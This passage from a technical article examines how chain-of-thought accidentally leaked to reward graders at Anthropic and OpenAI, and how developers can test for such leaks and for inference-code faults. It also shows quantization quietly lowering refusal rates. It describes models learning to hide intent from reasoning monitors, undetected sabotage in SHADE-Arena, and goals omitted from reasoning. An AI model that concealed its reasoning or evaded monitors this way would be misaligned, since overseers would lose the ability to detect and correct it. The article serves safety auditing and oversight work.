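| Does not mention the plan | Cheats | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the last column, cheating still increases the reward as long as the model doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, but made the models hide their intent.

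Even when the reward ignores a model's reasoning, that reasoning may not fully describe what the model is doing. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning does so. The company relies on the narrower claim that if a topic does not appear legibly in the reasoning, the model is probably not working through it in many successive steps, and complicated sabotage would usually need such steps. A reward that penalises suspicious reasoning could undermine even this claim by teaching a model to disguise the steps it writes down.

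### Three incidents at Anthropic

The first incident came more from a missing rule than from a bug. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) discloses that training put some pressure on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, which probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against this, and its staff had misunderstood one another about it. The confusion came to light only when METR, an independent evaluation nonprofit, asked questions. Anthropic says the lessons from the review supported changes to training meant to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

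Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a technical error that let the reward depend on reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (attempts at a task). In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number occurred late in training. The error may matter despite its rarity because candid reasoning is especially important for monitoring such requests, and little training remained after the late episodes that might have undone the effect.

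Two months later, Anthropic reported a much larger error in the risk update for Mythos Preview. Reward code had had access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score responses in place of human judges. The same error had affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's earlier report of a small leak in Opus 4.6 did not include this second one.

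Anthropic does not know whether the larger error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. A few measurements did worsen. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. In transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

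These results do not show that the leak was responsible. Anthropic suggests two other possible causes for the change in Opus 4.6. The model had learned from reasoning that earlier models wrote, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers, which graders are supposed to see. Only a second training run without the leak could separate the leak's effect from theirs.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6's reasoning contained information hidden in its choice of words. Researchers trained the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, once with the original reasoning and once with a paraphrase. The two versions performed very similarly, so the exact wording probably carried little hidden information. This test can't detect a bad intention that the reasoning leaves out, because the paraphrase leaves it out too.

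### OpenAI's disclosure and its tests for damage

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that graders had seen reasoning during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The company already had a policy against grading reasoning, and it found the breaches by running a new automatic detection system over past training runs.

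Before publishing, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Based on three kinds of evidence, OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

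OpenAI compared the scores of a grader that saw the reasoning with those of one that did not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both saw only the answer but had slightly different prompts. Any effect of seeing the reasoning was therefore no larger than the noise from a slight change in prompt.

OpenAI's monitorability score comes from a set of tests that measure how well a monitor can identify misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guan, Wang and colleagues had already released most of the test data and the code for the score in April (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026), so other developers can run the same comparison.

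OpenAI deliberately trained models with graders that rewarded particular features of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. It found that those features did not change substantially, even though all but one experiment exposed more samples to this pressure than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare effects. Two graders with different prompts might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, and the comparison could not then be used to detect that seeing the reasoning had changed 1% of the scores. Redwood suggests averaging the difference between the two kinds of grader over several prompts and dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward, which would be a more sensitive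 measure.

Redwood also describes a way for serious damage to escape all three tests. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it and otherwise reason as before, leaving the monitorability score unchanged. The share of all episodes involved would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%,

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives 150 in a million, which is a slip.) If the whole run came to ten trillion tokens, a size that Redwood offers only as a possibility, this would still be 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that so small a fraction of a very large run could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly reasoning degrades. The correction weakens that argument by a factor of ten, and outsiders cannot settle it because the size of the run is a commercial secret.

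The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed signs of this kind. Even if it had, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the model would have learned to omit its goals but not its plans. The loss of evidence would be more serious, because researchers might never learn that the model had such goals, and later models trained on its outputs might learn to omit their goals too.

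OpenAI's tests are therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a rare one. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing the post, but the reviewer notes that the post would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting its evidence.

### Were the developers' processes inadequate?

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had already criticised Anthropic more sharply, arguing that a company that cannot reliably carry out its own training plan cannot rely on its safety assessments either. The article estimates that somebody could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that one person could have built a process to catch most such errors in a couple of weeks. In what it calls wild speculation, it suggests that many groups were building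 training environments (sets of tasks together with the code that rewards them) in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

Anthropic had conceded much of this in the risk update. It wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, so the company may have taken more care elsewhere.

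Some readers doubted that the leak had any effect. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one argues that the reward for an office task depends on whether the model completed it, so the reasoning would be irrelevant even if the reward code had access to it. This is plausible if the code compares a final number with the right one, but much weaker if it uses a preference model, and Anthropic has confirmed that preference models sometimes received the reasoning. Another commenter replies that a reward model would naturally give a lower score to a stated intention to cheat.

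The same Redwood article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's disclosure later showed that the company had not always done so. A policy and considerable effort had failed to prevent the leak, which outsiders could not see. In a post on X in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that prevention "has to be built into the process". It said it was improving real-time detection of graded reasoning, safeguards against accidents, stress tests of monitorability, and the internal checks meant to catch such problems before deployment.

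Watching for a fall in monitorability is a poor substitute for these checks, because monitorability can fall for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion based on the institute's own pre-deployment tests. A developer who sees the score drop would not know whether a leak caused it, and a small leak might not change the score at all. It is easier to check directly what the graders receive.

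### Marking the reasoning

A simple test puts a unique marker in the reasoning and checks that no grader receives it:

1. Take a recorded episode and insert a new random string, such as 32 random letters and digits, into the reasoning. Use different strings at the beginning, middle and end, because the software may pass on only part of the text.
2. Insert another random string into the answer.
3. Run the real code that prepares the input for each grader, and record exactly what the grader would receive. If the input consists of tokens, convert them back to text.
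4. Fail the test if any input contains a string from the reasoning, or if the string from the answer is missing.

The string in the answer guards against a broken test. If the recording code looked in the wrong place, it would find no strings, and without this control the test would pass. The developer should also occasionally run the test on an environment with a deliberate leak and confirm that the test fails.

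Software should insert the strings after the model has finished writing, since a model asked to include a string might repeat it in its answer. The marked copies must not go into training. The test stops before any grader runs, so it takes very little compute, and developers can repeat it whenever an environment, the chat template or the code that separates reasoning from answers changes.

That last piece of code deserves the most attention. It has to find where the reasoning ends, which is difficult if a response reaches its length limit while the model is still reasoning. If the code then treats the whole text as the answer, the grader receives all the reasoning. Episodes with several turns are also likely to cause errors, because the model may reason again after each use of a tool. The test set should deliberately include such cases rather than rely on a random sample to contain them.

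A marker will not reveal a leak that changes the text, such as a summary of the reasoning that another model writes for the grader. To detect such leaks, Redwood Research proposes changing the reasoning while keeping the rest of the episode the same, and checking whether the reward changes. If the grader is not deterministic, the developer first needs to score the unchanged episode several times to measure how much the reward varies by chance. The new reasoning should contain something that would affect the score, such as an open admission of cheating. Replacing one bland paragraph with another might leave the reward unchanged even if the grader had access to the reasoning.

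The same tests should cover any filter that selects training examples. Before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, it let some filters read the reasoning in those transcripts. Discarding examples with suspicious reasoning has much the same effect as giving them a low reward, and a test that covered only graders would miss it.

A developer may want the reward to depend on reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. A developer who adopts such a method can list the environments where the reward may depend on reasoning and apply the marker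 test to all the others, where any leak would be unintended.

Passing these tests does not guarantee readable reasoning, because graders are supposed to read the answer, and training on answers can also change how a model reasons. Redwood thinks this effect, along with training on the outputs of earlier models, may well matter more than the small accidental leaks at OpenAI.

### How many episodes to test

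If a leak affects a fraction p of episodes at random, the chance that a sample of n episodes contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a leak affects 8% of episodes, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. If the leak affects 0.1% of episodes, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The other figures below come from the same formula.

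| Share of episodes that leak | 50 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, as for Mythos Preview | 98% | More than 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1.5%, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 53% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |

Redwood suggested that a person inspect 100 random inputs to the reward code. This would almost certainly have exposed the larger error at Anthropic, if the person knew that the inputs should not contain reasoning, but it would probably have missed the earlier one. To have a 95% chance of catching a leak that affects 0.1% of episodes, a developer needs to check about 3,000 random episodes. A program that searches for a marker can do this easily, while a person would have a lot to read.

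The formula assumes that leaks occur at random, but at Anthropic the larger error was confined to three kinds of task. Each environment may have its own reward code, so one can leak in every episode while the others never leak. Suppose a run draws equally on 200 environments and one of them always leaks. The overall rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 200 episodes would include a leak with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Testing one episode from each environment takes the same number of tests and is certain to find the leak.

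One episode is enough only if the environment leaks every time. If it leaks in 5% of its episodes, perhaps those that reach the length limit, the developer needs to check 59 episodes for a 95% chance of catching it. A small environment requires about as many episodes as a large one, because the number depends on the leak rate and hardly at all on the environment's size. Sampling in proportion to size would leave a rare set of misuse requests almost untested, and the first leak in Opus 4.6 occurred in such a set.

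The leak occurred disproportionately in the later parts of training, so sampling only at the start could easily have missed it. Developers should test each environment before it enters the run, repeat the test after any change to its code, and keep sampling until training ends.

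## Checking a change to inference code

Inference code runs a model whose weights are already fixed, so checking a change needs no training. Deciding what to compare is harder, because each level of comparison misses faults that another would catch.

| What the developer compares | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel's output with a high-precision calculation | Wrong arithmetic in that kernel | Correct kernels that the engine uses wrongly |
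| Logits on fixed text | Wrong weights, settings or arithmetic in the forward pass | Faults in preparing the input or choosing the token |
| Sampled tokens, using the same random numbers | Faults in the forward pass and in choosing the token | Faults that the sampled requests do not trigger |
| Whole answers | Broad changes in what the model writes | Small or rare changes |
| Benchmark scores | Large losses of ability | Changes that leave most answers correct |

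Comparisons near the top of the table need little data and help to locate a fault. Those near the bottom cover more of the software but are much less sensitive.

### Kernels and internal results

To test a kernel, a developer runs it on sample inputs, repeats the operation at high precision and compares the results. They rarely match exactly, so the developer also runs a simple implementation at the kernel's own precision to see how much error is normal. Suppose the high-precision result is 1.0000, the simple implementation gives 1.0020 and the new kernel gives 1.0025. The new kernel's error is 1.25 times the normal error, which is unremarkable. A result of 1.0100 would have five times the normal error and would need an explanation.

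A correct kernel can still produce wrong answers if the engine gives it the wrong data. In one SGLang bug, the Qwen3.5-4B model failed when engineers placed its early and late layers on different chips, because the second chip never loaded the weights of the final layer. Testing the kernels separately would not have revealed the missing weights.

Ekka, Gu and colleagues' diagnosis system, applies the same error ratio to every component of a model. An optimised engine divides a model into different components than the Hugging Face reference does. For example, vLLM combines three attention matrices that Hugging Face keeps separate. An AI agent therefore works out which components correspond and writes code to rearrange their results into the same shape. Ekka ignores brief spikes in the ratio, which usually come from mistakes in lining up the results.

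Ekka treats a ratio above 1.5 as suspicious. In the researchers' tests, at least 99% of sound components stayed below 1.41, while faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to about 1,094. That gap is much wider than the one around Plumbline's limit for gradients. Raising the threshold to 2.5 hardly changed the results.

On 17 real faults from vLLM and SGLang, Ekka included the faulty component among its top three candidates 80% of the time with one attempt and 88% with five. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four open bugs, and the engines' developers confirmed all four. These results apply to faults that engineers can reproduce, since the researchers left out cases that needed unavailable hardware or very specific combinations of requests. Gu and colleagues say Ekka is less suitable for scheduling faults and corrupted hardware. Ekka starts from a known problem, so developers need a separate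 test to detect one.

### Logits on fixed text

The developer gives the old and new code the same recorded text and compares their logits at every position. Both versions then have the same input at each position, even if they would have chosen different tokens earlier. If each version generated its own answer instead, the comparison would stop being useful after the first different token. Once one answer has "Queens" where the other has "New York City", the model is continuing two different texts, and its logits should differ even if both versions of the code are correct.

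The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the old code gives token i the probability P(i) and the new code gives it Q(i), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 under the old code and 0.69 and 0.31 under the new code. Then

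D = 0.70 ln(0.70 / 0.69) + 0.30 ln(0.30 / 0.31) ≈ 0.01007 − 0.00984 ≈ 0.0002 nats.

Whether 0.0002 is acceptable depends on the noise floor, which the developer can measure by running the old code on the same text with different batch sizes. Sometimes no tolerance is needed. vLLM (2026) reports that its engine can match the training code's log-probabilities bit for bit on DeepSeek-V4-Flash while keeping 91% of its throughput.

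An average over many positions can hide a serious change at one of them. Suppose only two tokens are possible at a position, and the probability of one falls from 0.70 to 0.20. The divergence there is about 0.58 nats. Averaging this with 9,999 unchanged positions gives about 0.00006, less than a third of the harmless-looking figure above. But that one token might decide whether the model begins to refuse or to comply. A developer should therefore check the largest divergences as well as the average, and include texts in the test where the model makes such decisions.

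How the developer feeds in the recorded text can also affect which kernels are tested. An engine can process a known text in a single pass, typically at three to five times the throughput of generating it, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). However, a single pass may use different kernels from those that generate text one token at a time. To test the generation kernels, the developer has to make the engine process part of the recorded text token by token, replacing each token it generates with the recorded one.

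Starting from recorded tokens also skips the code that turns a conversation into tokens. One of the four open bugs that Ekka diagnosed was in this code. For Gemma 3, vLLM had left out the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which lowered the model's score on mathematics problems. This code should have exactly one correct output, so the developer can require the old and new tokens to match exactly.

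### Three faults at Anthropic

A model can compute the right logits and still produce the wrong token. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a fault, one of three that overlapped in the company's service in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Main fixes | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | 4 to 18 September | Recording which type of server answers each production request |
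| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Comparing logits or tokens from the affected servers |
| Approximate top-k error | 25 August | 4 and 12 September | Comparing sampled tokens at many batch sizes |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for texts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

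The corrupted output came from a configuration mistake on servers that used Google's TPU chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

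The top-k error had a longer history. Before choosing a token, an engine often discards all but the k most probable ones. Finding these exactly used to be slow on TPUs, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method. In 2024 its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, because parts of the calculation used different precision and ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround that December. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

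The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. The errors occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. They also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the problem on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems. It then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

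Comparing logits would miss such a fault. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the engine should keep the top two. The faulty step returns B and C. The engine rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33 and never chooses A. The logits haven't changed, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new logits is zero.

Testing the top-k operation by itself might have revealed the bug, since the code that reproduced it gave correct results on ordinary processors. But the developer would have needed to try the right batch sizes, and even then the bug might not have appeared without the surrounding operations.

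### Why the existing tests did not reveal the faults sooner

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to a small "canary" group first. None of this revealed the faults before users began to complain. Early complaints looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ, and Anthropic started investigating only when they became more frequent in late August.

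Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one strange character in the middle of a calculation can still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that checks only the answer scores the response as correct. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The small share of affected requests made matters worse. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the model normally answers 80% of them correctly, and misrouting halves its chance of success. These figures are invented, apart from the share of misrouted requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the score falls by

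0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points.

The standard error of the score is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the fall. At 16%, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which would be easy to see, but only if the benchmark ran during that hour and its questions went through the same routing code as users' requests. A benchmark run on a separate test server would show no fall.

Safety evaluations have the same weakness, and they are also designed to detect other problems, such as harmful answers rather than syntax errors. Spot checks would have done little better. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, a random sample of 50 would have had only a 33% chance of including a misrouted one, and an engineer would still have had to recognise that answer as unusually poor.

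A canary release works best when a change causes immediate and obvious harm. The routing error was rare until 29 August, more than three weeks after it began, when a different and seemingly routine change made it common. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different types of server, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

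Afterwards, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. Running them in production should help with faults like the routing error, but only if the tests use the same software as customers. In April 2026, internal evaluations and staff use missed all three changes that had made Claude Code worse. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because Anthropic's staff were not using the public version.

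### Comparing sampled tokens

Developers often change the code that chooses tokens. According to its release notes, vLLM 0.26.0, from July 2026, no longer converts logits to 32-bit numbers before sampling. There is no sign that this caused harm, but a developer who compared logits recorded before that step would see no difference between the versions. The notes for vLLM 0.20.0 list a fix for a loss of accuracy caused by out-of-date sampled tokens, so Anthropic is not the only developer to have had faults at this stage.

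At temperature 0, a developer can simply check whether the new code picks the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures the choice is random, so two correct versions will normally choose different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called Token-DiFR, which gives both versions the same random numbers. Many engines, including vLLM, choose a token by adding a random number g(i), drawn from a particular distribution, to each logit z(i). The engine picks the token with the largest total

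z(i) + T g(i),

where T is the temperature. This gives each token the same chance as ordinary sampling would. If the old and new code use the same seed, the random numbers are identical, and only a difference in the logits or a fault in the sampler can change the choice.

To use the method, the developer generates text with the new code and gives that text to a trusted implementation. At each position, the trusted implementation calculates which token it would have chosen. The score is the gap between that token's total and the total for the token the new code chose, so it is zero when the two tokens are the same.

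Suppose the trusted code gives token A a total of 5.2, token B 5.1 and token C 1.2, so it would choose A. If the new code chose B, the score is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it chose C, the score is 4.0, which probably means something is wrong. Because the trusted code reads the new code's own text, one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

More than 98% of tokens usually match, so a single short answer provides little evidence. The researchers average the scores over a batch of tokens and compare the average with those from setups they consider correct. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch scores higher than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

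| Deliberate fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cache of earlier results stored in 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling bug similar to Anthropic's. For 1% of tokens, the sampler ignored the probabilities and chose at random from the top two or the top 32 candidates. The average score detected both versions of the bug on Llama 3.1 8B, but missed the top-two version on Qwen3-30B-A3B because the other 99% of tokens were sound and masked the errors. When they counted only the most extreme scores, about the top one in 10,000, they separated faulty and sound batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A developer should therefore calculate several summaries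 of the same scores, some to detect small changes to every token and others to detect rare large errors.

The results also depend on which differences the developer accepts as normal. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the trusted group included several types of chip and ways of dividing the model, which made small faults harder to see. When both versions ran on the same type of chip with the same settings, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all the faults reliably. The Hugging Face implementation differed from the vLLM reference about as much as the version with the 8-bit cache did, so the researchers left it out of the trusted group. Including it would have made a real fault of that size look normal.

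A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's activations. It can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens, because the activations differ even when the chosen token is the same. Like a comparison of logits, it can confirm that the model processed a text correctly, but not that the sampler chose that text correctly.

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, the details of the sampler and a shared seed, all of which a developer has for its own service. The developer can therefore check a random sample of production answers, generated with the routing and batch sizes used for real users. Grouping the scores by server would help, because if 0.8% of requests go to a faulty group of servers, that group's average may look clearly wrong while the overall average barely changes.

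A serious gap is that Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. They outline how to extend their method to cover it, but the inference engine would have to record how it chose each token.

### Comparing whole answers

Sometimes the two versions can't share random numbers, perhaps because the new sampler uses them in a different order. The developer can then ask whether both versions produce the same distribution of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test of this kind for customers who want to know whether a company is really serving the model it advertises. It needs only the text of the answers:

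1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several answers to each from both versions.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average these counts for pairs from the old version, pairs from the new version and mixed pairs.
4. Calculate the distance: the old average plus the new average, minus twice the mixed average.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two versions many times and recalculate the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the versions differ.

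Suppose two answers from the same version agree at 20 positions on average, while an old answer and a new answer agree at 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If shuffling rarely gives a distance above 2, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and limited answers to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time. The changes included storing the weights in fewer bits and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as the model's. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. This insensitivity is partly useful for checking code changes, since a good test should ignore harmless rounding.

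The test could also detect a small amount of additional training. When a model had been trained for one pass through 1,000 examples, the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. A broad change to a model may therefore show up in answers to unrelated prompts, but a change that affects only a few kinds of request may not.

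Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions, and 11 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was.

A flagged difference may not be a fault. Karvonen and colleagues found that two companies serving Llama 3.1 8B differed from the reference partly because they used an older chat template and system prompt. Even a difference with an innocent explanation matters to a developer checking a code change, because it means the change did more than intended.

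Token-DiFR is usually more efficient when both methods are possible. It needs one pass through each answer, and it can find small changes that tests of whole answers struggle to detect. Karvonen and colleagues cite another whole-answer test that needed about 100 reference answers per prompt and still could not reliably recognise a model stored in 8 bits.

A pass is weak evidence that two versions are the same. The test has a detection rate of 77.4%, so it misses nearly a quarter of the changes it was designed to find, and it doesn't cover prompts that the developer left out. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes the same point after using the test on unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The paper's prompts came from two benchmarks of difficult questions and two of harmful requests. A developer can also run the test on harmful requests, but it will show only that the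 answers changed. Somebody must still read them to see whether they became less safe.

### Benchmark scores and vLLM's releases

Benchmarks test the whole engine at once and are easier to explain than a divergence in nats. vLLM's developers rely heavily on them to decide whether a version is ready. Luu's *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* describes the process as of July 2026. Developers had merged 1,918 changes in June, averaging 64 a day, and the engine supported more than 1,000 types of model, so no person could examine the effect of each change on each model.

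The first layer of testing runs before a change is merged into the main code. vLLM has 266 test jobs in 37 groups, and software chooses which to run based on the files changed. An edit to the documentation may start a handful of jobs, while a change to important kernels can start more than 100. People maintain the list that maps files to tests, and Luu says it goes out of date quickly. A change could therefore pass because the relevant test never ran.

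The tests also have to be repeatable. Most jobs use an identical copy of the software environment, with every library fixed at a particular version. The project began doing this after tests that had passed on Monday failed on Wednesday, although no change to vLLM seemed responsible. The test system had automatically installed a new version of a kernel library, which caused the failures.

Each night, a program runs the full set of tests and compares the results with the previous night's. If a test newly fails, the program reads the logs, looks for the change that caused the failure and proposes reversing that change. It makes about 1.5 proposals a day and identifies the right failure and change about 70% of the time. Roughly three proposals a week are wrong, so a maintainer reviews every proposal before accepting it.

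These tests missed two faults in vLLM 0.20.0, released in May 2026. One broke gpt-oss when engineers split it across several NVIDIA Blackwell chips. The other greatly slowed DeepSeek V4 on GB200 systems. The project had to release two emergency versions within days. vLLM 0.20.1 focused on DeepSeek V4, and vLLM 0.20.2 included fixes for both models. Both faults were obvious once somebody ran each model on the affected hardware, but nobody had done so before the release.

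vLLM then added nightly tests of complete models. In July they covered 17 combinations of model and hardware. Each combination normally runs a speed test, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks (GSM8K, GPQA and AIME), and a benchmark of function calling, in which the model has to request the right action from other software. The system stores every question and answer, so an engineer can see what went wrong instead of only that a score fell.

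Luu writes that this system would have caught the faults in version 0.20.0. This claim is convincing for gpt-oss if the tests split the model across chips. It is less certain for DeepSeek V4, because GB200 systems had not yet been added to the tests. The tests did include the B200, a closely related chip, but they would have caught the slowdown only if it also occurred there.

The project releases a new version about every two weeks. On a Monday, the release manager chooses the recent version of the code with the best test results. Each release candidate must then pass the full set of test jobs, the speed tests and the accuracy tests. If engineers add a fix, they create a new candidate and rerun all three sets of tests. If no candidate passes by the end of the week, the release is delayed.

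The accuracy gate can miss small faults. If a model solves 95% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error of its score is about 0.6 percentage points, so a fault that spoils one answer in 200 would be hard to notice. Comparing logits or sampled tokens could find many such faults with far less text.

None of the listed accuracy tests measures safety. They cover mathematics, reasoning and function calling, and contain no harmful requests that the model should refuse. No post title on vLLM's blog up to early December 2026 mentions a safety test either, though the project could have added one without writing about it. With the tests Luu describes, a version of vLLM could pass all three gates even if it made a model more likely to answer dangerous requests.

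## Testing whether refusals and other safety behaviour have moved

Whether a model refuses a dangerous request often depends on the first few words of its answer. A code change that slightly alters the probabilities of those words can make the model comply instead of refusing, without making it worse at mathematics or general knowledge. Developers therefore have to test refusals directly, by sending the model dangerous requests.

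### Stable quality with fewer refusals

Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Developers often check the quantized model only for quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that is enough to detect changes in safety behaviour.

The study covers six models in different number formats, for 51 combinations in total. Six of these are baselines, and the other 45 are compressed versions to compare with them. Kadadekar measured the quality of ordinary answers with three automatic scores and gave each version 468 safety prompts. These included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and questions about truthfulness and social bias. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than two percentage points while its refusal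 rate fell by at least ten. Nine versions met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. Five of them appear below.

| Model | Format | Quality score (points) | Refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
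| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K, about 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

GPTQ and AWQ, two common quantization methods, produced seven of the nine hidden dangers. With Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on personal computers, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 2.7 points. Quality scores did not distinguish the safe versions from the dangerous ones. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

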